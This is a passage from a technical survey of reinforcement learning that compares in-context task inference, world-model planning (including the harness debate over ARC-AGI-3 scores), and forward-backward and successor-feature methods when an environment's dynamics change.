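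Some of the tests described above cannot show whether an agent generalises to new tasks. For example, VariBAD's simulated robots had only two possible tasks, running forwards or backwards, and the agent had trained on both. The Dark Room is more informative because DPT went directly to goals it had never trained on. A network that headed for the nearest training goal would have stopped in the wrong cell and earned nothing, so DPT must have used the reward's actual location. However, every task in the Dark Room has the same form, and the network only had to infer one unknown position.

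Laskin and colleagues tested a larger change, using bandits with ten arms. Rewards were under odd-numbered arms 95% of the time in training and under even-numbered arms 95% of the time in the test. Algorithm Distillation did nearly as well as the algorithm it had copied, while RL² did much worse than it had on its training tasks. Wang and colleagues argue that memorised tasks cannot explain this, and that the only plausible explanation is some form of reinforcement learning in the forward pass. But some rewards in training were under even-numbered arms, so a network that only recognised tasks would have had examples to match. It would have favoured odd-numbered arms at first, then adjusted as it saw which arms gave rewards.

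The theory supports both views. Lee and colleagues' theorem describes a network that recognises tasks, since posterior sampling chooses among the tasks in the training distribution. Their upper bound on DPT's regret is proportional to the largest ratio of a task's probability in the test to its probability in training. If a test task never occurs in training, this ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The TD results describe a network that learns, because TD gives correct values for any rewards and transition probabilities, including ones unlike anything in training.

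The difference between inferring a task and learning it is partly one of degree. A Bayesian agent only rules out possibilities it started with, but if it started with enough of them, this amounts to learning.

Moeini and colleagues quote a complaint by Krishnamurthy and colleagues that these networks adapt because they were trained explicitly on examples of adaptation. Moeini and colleagues accept that this may be true of networks that copy other agents, but correctly point out that it is false of networks trained only on reward. Their reply does not answer the sceptic's first objection, because a network trained only on reward could still discover that recognising tasks is the best way to earn it, and on a narrow range of training tasks it probably would.

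To tell whether a network is learning a new task or only recognising one from training, researchers need a test task whose best policy differs from the best policy for every training task. They can then calculate the highest score that any of those training-task policies would earn on the test task. A network that only recognises tasks should level off at or below that score, however long its history grows, while one that learns should eventually exceed it. Tests on tasks far outside the training tasks come closest to this design.

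Suppose an agent in the five-cell corridor trained with the reward always in cell 1 or cell 5, and now earns 1 each time it arrives in cell 4. It starts in cell 3 and has 20 steps. If it acts as though the reward were in cell 5, it passes through cell 4 once, stays in cell 5 and earns 1. If it learns from the reward it received in cell 4, it can step in and out of that cell and earn up to 10.

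## Building a model of the new task and planning in it

An agent that has found the reward in cell 4 of the corridor must still work out how best to use its remaining steps. It could do this by trial and error, but if it knows where each button leads, it can compare sequences of presses before making any of them. This takes a world model, which predicts what follows each action, and a planner, which searches those predictions for a good sequence. Supporters of this approach think an agent should learn how its surroundings work, then choose its actions by search once it knows the task.

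### Prediction and search

A simple and common way to plan is model predictive control. From its current state s₀, the agent considers many sequences of H actions. It uses its model f to predict the states each sequence would produce, ŝₖ₊₁ = f(ŝₖ, aₖ), and adds up the rewards it would earn there:

R(ŝ₁) + γR(ŝ₂) + … + γᴴ⁻¹R(ŝ_H).

It then carries out only the first action of the best sequence, observes where it lands, and plans again from there.

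The model and the reward are separate in this calculation. If the reward moves from cell 4 to cell 2, the agent replaces R and runs the same search over the same predictions. R can be any function of the predicted states, so the agent isn't limited by a fixed number of features, as successor features and FB are. However, the agent must search at every step, which Di Ventura and colleagues' strict definition of zero-shot excludes.

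New dynamics are harder because they make f wrong. If someone swaps the buttons, the agent presses "right" in cell 3, expects to reach cell 4 and arrives in cell 2. How much it can learn from this depends on the form of its model. A table with one entry for each cell and button has ten entries, and this observation corrects only one of them. If the model is instead a rule, "right adds 1 to the cell number and left subtracts 1", the agent can correct it for every cell by swapping the two signs. That correction is right only if the buttons are swapped in every cell, not just in cell 3.

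Small errors also add up over long plans. If each prediction is right 99% of the time and one mistake spoils the plan, a 50-step plan has a 61% chance of working. Replanning after every step limits the effect of these errors. The search also looks for the highest predicted return, so it tends to pick sequences whose results the model overestimates, much as FB picks overestimated actions when its data are poor.

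### Models that infer the context

A model trained on several contexts can be wrong in all of them. Suppose the buttons were swapped in half of the training episodes. A network trained to minimise squared error will predict that pressing "right" in cell 3 leaves the agent in cell 3, because 3 is the average of 2 and 4, but the agent never stays there. The usual remedy is to give the model a summary z of the last few transitions, so that it predicts the next state as f(s, a, z). PEARL and VariBAD infer a similar summary but give it to a policy.

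Seo, Lee and colleagues (2020) took this further in *Trajectory-wise Multiple Choice Learning for Dynamics Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. Their model has several output heads, each of which makes its own prediction. For each stretch of M steps in the training data, they trained only the head that had predicted the whole stretch best, with the loss

minₕ (1/M) Σ −log fₕ(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ).

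Each head gradually specialises in one group of similar dynamics, although nobody labels the groups. In the corridor, one head could learn the normal controls and another the swapped ones. Judging the heads over whole stretches of steps helps because a single step often fits several contexts. For example, a robot with a damaged leg may move normally until it puts weight on that leg. In a new environment, the agent plans with whichever head best predicted its most recent steps.

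This works if the new dynamics resemble some group from training, but a new kind of object may fit none of the heads. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations*. Their model consists of hidden variables and a graph of which ones affect which. In a new environment, the agent first re-estimates a few numbers that describe how the dynamics differ from before. If its predictions are still poor, it adds new variables, for instance to represent an enemy that did not appear in the easier levels of CoinRun. Finally, it removes the variables and links it does not need. This adaptation requires only a few samples, but it is fine-tuning because it changes the agent's weights.

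### Whether a capable agent must have a world model

An agent without a planner may still have learned everything that a world model contains. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this claim in *General Agents Contain World Models*. They consider an agent that receives goals with up to n stages, such as "reach this state, then that one". For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They show that an observer can calculate each transition probability p from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

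√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof estimates the transition probability p from the agent's choices between bets. In the slippery corridor, pressing "right" moves the agent right with probability 0.8. Suppose the agent will press "right" at B ten times, returning to B after each press, and must first bet either that at most k presses will work or that more than k will. The first bet wins with probability 0.32 if k is 7 and 0.62 if k is 8. A competent agent therefore switches to the first bet when k rises from 7 to 8, which shows that p is near 0.8. Longer goals give more precise estimates. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.06.

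The assumptions are strong. The environment must have fixed dynamics and finitely many states, all fully visible, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. The agent must also be competent at every goal of up to n stages, with n greater than 1. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that pursues only immediate goals can be optimal without revealing anything useful about the transition probabilities.

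The theorem rules out an agent that becomes competent at a wide range of long goals without learning the dynamics in some form. It does not show that the agent plans, or that any part of it works as a separate model. A table of the best action for every goal and history would also meet the conditions, since an observer could recover the dynamics from it. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer planning to policies derived in advance.

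It also covers only new goals in an unchanged environment. An earlier theorem, in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), allows the environment to change. It shows that if an agent stays close to optimal under a large set of interventions, which alter how particular variables behave, then its policies determine an approximate causal model of the environment, or an exact one if the agent is optimal. But the theorem assumes that the agent receives a description of each intervention and that its decision cannot affect the variables that determine its payoff. This second assumption holds for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, because the umbrella does not change the weather, but not for a robot that moves objects around.

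Neither theorem applies to an agent that enters an environment without knowing the dynamics or the goal, so what such an agent needs has to be determined by experiment.

### Games without instructions

The most direct test so far is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar, turn-based puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that the agent receives a grid of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours and a set of legal actions, but nobody tells it which cells form an object, what the actions do or how to win. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the agent sees only each new frame and the number of its current level, so it gets no sign of success until it completes a level.

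Both the dynamics and the reward are therefore hidden, but people can work them out. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that at least two people independently beat each game in the final set. Some games are much harder than others. All ten people who tried one game completed it, while only six of the 12 who tried another did.

According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3*, 25 of the games are public, 55 are semi-private and 55 are fully private. ARC Prize does not accept public-set scores as a measure of progress, because developers can tune their systems to those games. The public set is also easier than the semi-private set for at least some models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, run with the same software on both, scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private set.

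The score, called Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the number of actions the agent took on each level with a human baseline, the median number among first-time players who finished that level. The agent earns (h/a)² for a level, where h is the baseline and a is the agent's number of actions. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1%. An agent earns nothing for a level it doesn't finish.

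Each level of a game is weighted by its number, so later levels count more. In a six-level game, an agent that finishes the first three levels at the human pace and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or 29%. The overall score is the average over all games, and playing faster than the baseline cannot raise a game's score above 100%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, because slower players lose marks and some never finish.

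This way of scoring favours planning, because each action in the game counts but the agent can simulate as many actions as it likes without lowering its score. An agent that needed thousands of practice episodes would score almost nothing, even if it ended up playing perfectly.

### From 0.51% to 100%

Zeng and colleagues report that the best model at launch scored 0.51% on the semi-private set. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 game runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both still scored below 1%. GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.78% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% two weeks later, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9%.

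That last score depends on Astra's harness, the software around a language model that manages its memory, tools and actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. The score rose to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises the earlier parts of long conversations (compaction). Across the benchmark, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

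Later models show the same gap. The table gives semi-private scores, and most of those for later models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a report on the results that ARC Prize released on 4 December.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
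| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's results page lists one score for each model and does not name the harness. For the last four models in the table, that score either matches the right-hand column or is too far from the standard harness's score to have come from that harness. Comparing the listed scores from July to September therefore means comparing models that had different kinds of memory.

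ARC Prize also runs a competition for open-source agents, which must play hidden games offline on limited hardware. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won it in December with 72.56%. The small team's agent scored more than twice as high as the best verified model had in July, though on different games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers a $700,000 grand prize for a score of 100%, which nobody has claimed.

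### Model or harness

The dispute over these scores began in July, when OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol's context still held its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so in effect it had to work out the game again on every move. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest messages.

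OpenAI then ran Sol with two settings that it uses in its own products, one that retained the reasoning and one that used compaction instead of deletion. Sol's score on the public set rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output text. The model's weights were the same in both runs. An agent that infers a game's rules but forgets them before its next move gains little and wastes a lot of computation inferring them again.

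The Decoder reports that ARC Prize replied that its official scores use a standard setup, without any provider's special settings, to keep comparisons between models fair. OpenAI argues that a benchmark always measures a model together with its settings. It trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so it says a harness that removes this reasoning tests them under conditions few users will encounter.

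With the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the Provider Adapter, it stayed between 98.4% and 99.9% over the same range. This would be expected if the Standard harness makes the model reconstruct its understanding of the game at each move, because thinking harder can then make up for some of the missing memory. Higher effort also cut the cost of the Standard runs from about $48,000 to about $26,000, because Astra needed fewer actions to solve the games.

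Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none. With that setting, the model should have little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the benefit in that case probably came from keeping a better record of the game. We can't tell from OpenAI's July experiment which setting matters more, because the published scores are for both settings together.

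Constantin is right that the widely repeated comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% is misleading, since the two scores come from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. But the headline claim that the score came from the harness goes too far. The Provider Adapter contains no information about the games, and it preserves only records of play and what the model itself wrote. With the same kind of memory, Sol reached only 38.3%, even on the set that was easier for it. To do well, a model has to both work out the rules and remember them.

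The Standard harness is still useful for comparing models, particularly on how well they choose what to write down. But it does not measure the model alone, because deciding what to delete is as much a design choice as deciding what to keep.

Other harnesses do more than preserve memory. NVIDIA (2026) credits its AVO agent system with raising Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. The 30% matches the model's score on the semi-private set, but ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* scores outside developers' ARC-AGI-3 systems on the public set, so the two figures may come from different games.

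### Writing the rules as a program

Many of the systems built for ARC-AGI-3 store their world model as computer code. Zeng and colleagues designed their Schema harness around this idea. It makes a language model work through a cycle:

1. Decide what the grid contains, by grouping cells into objects and choosing which of their properties to track.
2. Write a program that takes the current state and an action and returns the next state.
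3. Run the program on the actions taken so far and compare its predictions with what actually happened. If they differ, revise the program.
4. Search inside the program for a sequence of actions that should reach the suspected goal.
5. Carry out the plan in the real game, and return to the earlier steps if something unexpected happens.

Code suits this job because a short rule can cover many situations. In the five-cell corridor, the whole model might be "right: x becomes the smaller of x + 1 and 5; left: x becomes the larger of x − 1 and 1". If the buttons turn out to be swapped, the agent has to edit one line. It can then test the new version on its entire history without taking another action. A neural network would normally need many more examples to make the same correction, and the change might make it less accurate elsewhere.

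A program can reproduce everything the agent has seen and still be wrong. Suppose the agent is in a corridor of five cells and has only moved between cells 2 and 4. One program has walls at both ends, and another has the corridor wrap round, so that going right from cell 5 leads to cell 1. Both reproduce the history. To find out which is right, the agent has to go to cell 5 and press "right", even if no reward is likely there. The goal is even harder to check, because until the agent has completed a level, its history contains no example of winning, and any rule it writes for what counts as a win is a guess.

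Schema scored 95.35% on the public set with GPT-5.6 Sol, and 98.98% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Three harnesses can therefore be compared on the public set with the same model.

| What surrounds GPT-5.6 Sol | Public-set score |
|---|---|
| Official harness, which discards reasoning | 13.3% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.35% |

The comparison slightly favours Schema because Zeng and colleagues ran Sol at its second-highest effort setting, reran any game that scored below 80 at the highest setting, and kept the better score. These reruns raise the average but are unlikely to explain a difference of 57 points. Memory alone gave Sol about a third of the improvement, and most of the rest seems to come from making it write down its theory of the game, test it and plan with it.

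It is less clear which of these steps matters most. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, raises this problem about an earlier agent of the same kind. That agent wrote the rules as a program, simplified the program at intervals and checked that it reproduced the history exactly, so its score could not show which of the three was responsible for the result. The same objection applies to Schema.

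Some evidence suggests that a good record of the game can account for much of an agent's performance. One method, from the developers of the agent-building software kit Strands Agents, stores the history in an external log and retrieves only the parts the model needs. It scored about as well as Schema and another specialised harness while using between a sixth and a quarter of the tokens. Faisal reports that the winner of ARC Prize's first paper award for 2026 also gives the model its complete history and lets it search that history with code. The Duck, an earlier agent from Tufa Labs that won ARC Prize's June milestone prize, plays by writing and running Python, and it did worse when its developers added hand-made tools.

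These agents may still build models of the game without being told to. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra wrote each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state and plan its moves, though neither of ARC Prize's harnesses requires this. The contrast with Schema may therefore reflect when the language models were built. In July, a harness could help a great deal by imposing a method that the model did not follow reliably on its own. By September, a stronger model was following a similar method unprompted.

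Astra's behaviour also makes it hard to separate planning with a model from inferring the task from experience. Astra learns each game in context, as RL² does, but it also adds an explicit model to its history and uses that model to plan. It starts with general knowledge of objects, games and programming, not just practice on related tasks, and can apply that knowledge to rules it has never seen.

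ARC-AGI-3 is an unusually good setting for models written as code. The grid is fully digital, nothing moves while the agent thinks, and a program can often reproduce the rules exactly, so a single wrongly predicted cell shows that the program has a mistake. For a robot walking on wet grass, predictions never match sensor readings exactly. The robot has to decide whether a small error is noise or a sign that the ground has changed, and it may have to decide quickly to avoid falling.

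## What changed dynamics do to policies learned in advance

An agent that plans with a world model can correct the model when an action has an unexpected effect. Successor features and FB store only where each policy leads in the long run, so they have no such model to correct. These long-run predictions are valid only for the dynamics in the training data.

In the three-cell corridor, the episode ends when the agent reaches A or C, the cells at either end. The agent has stored that "left" leads to A and "right" leads to C. With a reward of 1 at C, it values "right" at 1 and "left" at 0. If someone swaps the controls, the agent still chooses "right" and predicts a reward of 1, but it reaches A and earns 0. It repeats the mistake in every episode because the method never compares the prediction with the result.

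Adding swapped controls to the training data doesn't solve the problem if the agent can't tell which episodes had them. With an equal mix, each button led to C half the time, so the agent values both at 0.5 and has no basis for choosing between them. If nine episodes in ten had normal controls, it values "right" at 0.9 and always presses it, which is wrong whenever the controls are swapped.

Storing a separate table for each setting isn't enough either, because the agent still has to know which table applies. Generalised policy improvement scores each action by its highest value under any stored policy. The table for normal controls gives "right" a value of 1, and the table for swapped controls gives "left" a value of 1, so the two buttons tie again.

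### How far a local change spreads

Swapping the controls changes what every action does, but a single new wall can also make many stored predictions wrong. Suppose an agent in the five-cell corridor has stored the discounted visits to cell 5 under "always go right", with a discount of 0.9. The totals are 7.29 from cell 1, 8.1 from cell 2 and 9 from cell 3. If a wall is then built between cells 3 and 4, all three totals should drop to zero. An agent that learns them by temporal differences lowers the total for cell 3 by at most a tenth each time it bumps into the wall, and the totals for cells 1 and 2 don't change until it returns to those cells. An agent with a one-step model can change one entry in the model and recalculate all the totals from it.

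*Uncertainty-aware transfer across tasks using hybrid model-based successor feature reinforcement learning* (2023) describes the same difficulty in a task where a barrier moves. Temporal-difference learning could not update the successor features of states that the change did not directly affect. Two methods that learned a one-step model needed fewer samples for the altered task than for the original.

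The stored totals also depend on the policy, which causes trouble even when the dynamics stay fixed. Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017), in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, moved the goal between the four corners of a 10 × 10 grid and always started the agent in the opposite corner. Episodes averaged 34.5 steps with successor features and 99.5 with an ordinary value-learning method. But in a run where the agent kept choosing 30% of its actions at random, it learned the first goal and then ran out of time on the others. Its successor features described the route to the old goal, and it never relearned them. Universal successor features and FB reduce this problem by training a whole family of policies, but new dynamics change both the best policy and the totals for every policy in the family.

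### Interference in FB

The corridor example shows how FB inherits the fault. With normal controls, its forward vectors were (2, 0) for "left" and (0, 2) for "right". With an equal mix of normal and swapped episodes, both become (1, 1). A reward at C gives the task vector (0, ½), so each button is worth 0.5. No other task vector would help, because identical forward vectors give both buttons the same value, whatever the reward.

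Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, call this interference. They trained FB on a 9 × 9 grid in which the open doors moved from episode to episode, while the agent saw only its coordinates. For one cell, they then recorded which action FB ranked highest under each of many random task vectors. After training on a single layout, the action was the same for most vectors, probably because most goals lay beyond the same open door. After training on several layouts, the action varied across vectors, and the resulting policy performed poorly even in the layouts it had trained on.

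FB's training loss makes this worse in longer tasks, because it uses one step of real data and FB's own estimate for everything after that. FB therefore learns from mixed data as if a coin toss set the controls at every press. No training episode worked that way, and no plan of more than one step would be reliable if one did.

The fault is not limited to FB. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested both FB and TD-JEPA on a grid whose cells could be shuffled so that any two might be neighbours. The better of the two methods adapted to new rewards when it was trained on one arrangement, but its performance collapsed when it was trained on several.

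### What the regret bound proves

Bobrin and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. If rewards are never larger than R, the average return that FB loses in a new environment is at most

3R/(1 − γ) × (εₖ + Δ).

Here εₖ is the worst error across k training environments when F and B are the best possible for all of them together, and Δ is the extra error from limited data and imperfect training. Adding an environment cannot lower εₖ, because the worst case is then taken over a larger set.

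The formula is only an upper limit on the loss, so it does not prove that FB must fail or that more environments make it worse. The loss can shrink even when the limit rises. Extra environments may also bring extra data and so reduce Δ, as Bobrin and colleagues acknowledge. The limit is also very loose. In the mixed corridor, εₖ is 1, so with γ = 0.9 the formula gives a limit of 30, although the agent can lose at most 1. The experiments are much better evidence of interference than the theorem.

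### Inferring the dynamics first

Belief-FB, the first remedy from Bobrin and colleagues, gives FB information about the current environment's dynamics. A transformer takes a set of transitions (state, action and next state) from one environment and compresses them into a vector h. It learns by predicting next states from h, so h has to capture whatever distinguishes that environment from the others. The transformer ignores the order of the transitions and receives no rewards. FB then trains as usual, except that the forward network receives h alongside the task vector z. All environments share the same backward network, because giving it h made the results worse.

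In the corridor, one recorded press is enough to tell whether the controls are swapped. If "right" led to A, h indicates that they are, and the forward network can give "left" the vector (0, 2) and "right" the vector (2, 0). With the reward at C, "left" is then worth 1.

The agent needs to try the controls before the test starts. Before Belief-FB has to perform the task, it receives a reward-free trajectory collected in the new environment by a policy that explores at random. Kirk and colleagues' definition of zero-shot excludes such data. Without such data, an agent in the closed corridor can't test the controls and then use what it learned, because the first press ends the episode. In the larger mazes, Belief-FB performed poorly when the trajectory was shorter than one episode, and its performance stopped improving once the trajectory was longer than that.

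Rotation-FB also changes which vectors z the agent practises with. Ordinary FB draws them from all directions, whatever the environment, while Rotation-FB draws them from a cone around h. Each kind of dynamics then gets its own region of the space, which the forward network can fit separately. A parameter κ controls how narrow the cones are.

A second theorem shows that the error then depends on the number of environments in the most crowded cone instead of the total number. The proof assumes that each cone has its own network weights, but the real networks share weights between cones, so the theorem describes an idealised version. Narrow cones may also have a drawback, because the agent practises fewer kinds of task in each environment. The tests covered only reaching goals, running forward and handling objects, so they probably reveal little of that drawback.

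### Known and unknown environments

Bobrin and colleagues compared the methods in two kinds of maze with hidden layouts, on a four-legged "ant" in wind from a hidden direction, and on a robot scene with varying friction. The mazes had 30 training layouts and 20 unseen ones. Each entry below gives the score in training environments, then in unseen ones.

| Method | Four Rooms | Point-mass maze | Ant in wind | Varying friction |
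|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB | 0.25 / 0.15 | 0.20 / 0.10 | 390 / 250 | 0.40 / 0.20 |
| HILP | 0.40 / 0.20 | 0.45 / 0.25 | 410 / 410 | 0.50 / 0.30 |
| FB given the environment's identity | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.92 / 0.08 | 780 / 50 | 0.95 / 0.00 |
| Belief-FB | 0.70 / 0.40 | 0.76 / 0.45 | 680 / 550 | 0.60 / 0.45 |
| Rotation-FB | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.55 | 740 / 640 | 0.70 / 0.55 |

The agent that knew the environment's identity received an arbitrary label for each environment. It scored 0.90 in the Four Rooms training layouts, compared with 0.25 for ordinary FB. FB's networks can therefore store good policies for 30 layouts at once, and ordinary FB does badly because it lacks the information to tell the layouts apart.

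In unseen layouts the same agent scored 0.10, below even ordinary FB. A label is useful only to an agent that has already learned which environment it refers to. The vector h is more like a description of the environment, so a new environment can receive a vector close to those of similar ones. In the wind experiment, the inferred vectors lay almost exactly on a circle, ordered by wind direction, and the vectors for the four unseen directions fell in the correct positions among them.

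Part of the gain over ordinary FB comes from the extra trajectory, which FB had no way to use. The experiments don't show how much a simpler method would have gained from the same data. Belief-FB also improved with more training layouts, rapidly up to about 25 and then almost not at all. Bobrin and colleagues say this agrees with their first theorem, but the limit in that theorem only loosens as environments are added, so it does not predict improvement. A more likely reason is that the transformer needs training on enough kinds of layout to describe a new one.

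### A memory instead of a trajectory

Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2025), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, let the agent infer the dynamics while it performs the task. They gave the forward network, the backward network and the policy each a recurrent memory of recent observations and actions. To vary the dynamics, they multiplied the mass and damping of three simulated bodies by the same factor. They trained the agents on data collected at 0.5 and 1.5 times the normal values, then tested interpolation at 1.0 and extrapolation at 2.0.

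| Body | FB at 1.0 | FB with memory at 1.0 | FB at 2.0 | FB with memory at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 476 | 453 | 369 | 586 |
| Quadruped | 551 | 767 | 333 | 704 |
| Walker | 637 | 635 | 316 | 478 |

Ordinary FB interpolated well on two of the three bodies, where it matched an agent trained in the test dynamics. This is to be expected of a method that averages, since 1.0 is the average of 0.5 and 1.5.

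The methods' scores diverged when the agents had to extrapolate. Ordinary FB scored between 22% and 50% lower with mass and damping scaled by 2.0 than by 1.0, while FB with memory scored higher than ordinary FB on all three bodies. On Cheetah and Quadruped, FB with memory also slightly beat the agent trained in the test dynamics. Jeen and colleagues suggest that this agent had poor data because the exploring policy struggled to move a body with doubled mass and damping. The Cheetah scores also varied a lot between runs. Giving FB its last four observations and actions made it worse in five of the six comparisons, so the form of the memory matters.

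These results cover two training values and one value outside them. They show that a memory helps when the body is moderately heavier, but they give little evidence about other kinds of change in dynamics.

### Separate weights for reward and dynamics

*A New Representation of Successor Features for Transfer across Dissimilar Environments* described such transfer as an open problem in 2021.

The paper proposed learning new successor features for each target environment with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that also estimates how uncertain its predictions are. In *Robust Successor Features*, Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) instead write each transition probability as a weighted sum of fixed features, much as successor features do for the reward. The weights **p** describe the environment. In the corridor, the features could be "normal" and "swapped", and weights of 0.8 and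 0.2 would describe a slippery floor. The agent learns a matrix τ for each state, action and stored policy, and computes values as **p**ᵀτ**w**, where **w** holds the reward weights.

The test used a 3 × 4 grid with one good exit, one bad exit and moves that sometimes slip sideways. Both the new method and ordinary universal successor features trained on four combinations of slipperiness and step cost, with moves that succeeded 65% or 95% of the time. The ordinary features' value estimates were most accurate when moves succeeded slightly under 80% of the time, close to the training average. Across 620 combinations, the ordinary features chose the best action in 86.7% of states, compared with 93.6% for the new method. The new method received the true weights for each test environment, so this result does not show that it can identify the dynamics for itself.

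Nikulski and colleagues also extend the guarantee for generalised policy improvement to changed dynamics. One term in the guarantee is small only if every stored task, not just the nearest, has dynamics close to the new ones, because any stored task can determine the chosen action. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of up to 1, a shift of half a percentage point in one transition probability can raise this term to 18, although no return can exceed 10. The guarantee shows why mismatched dynamics are harmful, but it is too loose to predict how much return an agent will lose.

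### Changing the reward to suit the dynamics

A behavioural foundation model already has policies for many rewards, and one of them may happen to suit the new dynamics. Jeen and Cullen (2024), in *Dynamics Generalisation with Behaviour Foundation Models*, search for it by altering the reward. Their method, Contextual-FB, adds to the reward for each recorded transition the amount

Δr = log P_test(s′ | s, a) − log P_train(s′ | s, a).

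If a transition is ten times less likely in the new environment than in training, its reward is reduced by about 2.3. Two classifiers estimate this adjustment, Δr, by learning to tell training data apart from data collected in the new environment. FB then computes a task vector from the adjusted rewards without changing its own networks.

In a maze with new obstacles, ordinary FB tried to go through gaps that were now blocked. Its scores for three goals were 250, 112 and 88 out of 1,000. Contextual-FB scored 890, 676 and 395. These scores were close to FB's for the same goals before the obstacles appeared, except for a moderate drop on the second.

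The method assumes that every transition possible in the new environment was also possible in training. This mostly holds when a passage is blocked, because the agent can take another route it already knows, but it fails when the controls are swapped. In the corridor, "left" never led to C in training, so the recorded transitions don't include the move the agent needs. The method penalises both recorded moves equally, and the agent keeps pressing "right". Contextual-FB also has to train new classifiers for each environment. When Bobrin and colleagues trained it on many layouts and tested it on unseen Four Rooms layouts, it scored 0.18, barely above ordinary FB.

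### What the training data must cover

The theorems behind Belief-FB rest on a weaker assumption called coverage, which requires every combination of state and action from which the agent may start in the test to occur in the training data. It places no requirement on what happened after the action. The corridor with swapped controls satisfies coverage because the agent pressed both buttons at B in training. Ordinary FB still fails there, so coverage is not enough without some way to identify the dynamics.

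New dynamics can take the agent to states that its data doesn't cover. A heavier robot may sag into postures that the lighter one never reached, or an open door may lead to a room that was always shut. FB has no reliable predictions for those states. It also can't properly represent a reward there, because it computes the task vector as an average over recorded states, and a reward in a room missing from the data adds nothing to that average.

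The trajectory used to identify the environment must also cover the places where environments differ. If two layouts differ only in a distant door, an agent can't tell them apart from a random walk that never reaches the door. Bobrin and colleagues acknowledge that random exploration could fail in more complex environments, and Jeen and colleagues expect similar problems with data from a robot that had little freedom to move.

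### From simulation to real robots

A real robot never behaves exactly like its simulation, so deployment changes the dynamics. In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) transferred an FB model to a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 controlled joints. They used the FB-CPR method behind Meta Motivo and randomised the simulated robot's masses, friction, joint offsets and centre of mass, along with pushes and sensor noise. The policy takes a history of observations and actions as input, as the policy for OpenAI's robot hand did. During training, the networks that evaluate its actions also receive the simulator's full state.

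Without retraining, the real robot followed recorded motions, reached target poses, pursued new rewards and recovered from large pushes. In simulation, Li and colleagues compared the deployable model with an idealised version that saw the full state and was never exposed to randomised physics. The deployable model earned 26% less reward, but its error in following motions was only 2% higher. Because the two models differed in both the information they received and the physics they were exposed to, the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the loss.

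Grigsby and colleagues isolate more clearly how much varied physics worsens performance, though only in simulation. They trained models of the same robot with and without changes in wind and gravity, and measured how far its joints strayed from recorded motions.

| Training | Error in familiar dynamics | Error outside the training range |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dynamics | 117.2 | 194.7 |
| Varied dynamics | 132.7 | 151.6 |
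| Varied dynamics, with inferred context | 121.5 | 145.9 |

Training on varied dynamics made the robot less accurate in familiar dynamics, but inferring the context recovered nearly three-quarters of the lost accuracy. Outside the training range, most of the improvement came from the varied training, and inferring the context added little.

The humanoid also had recorded human motion to guide it, but comparable recordings are scarce for four-legged robots. Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, trained FB for a quadruped using only data the agent collected itself in simulation. When the agent practised random tasks, its data became less varied over time, and the robot dragged its feet. A penalty for unnatural movement stopped the dragging but made exploration worse, probably because standing still was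 the safest way to avoid the penalty.

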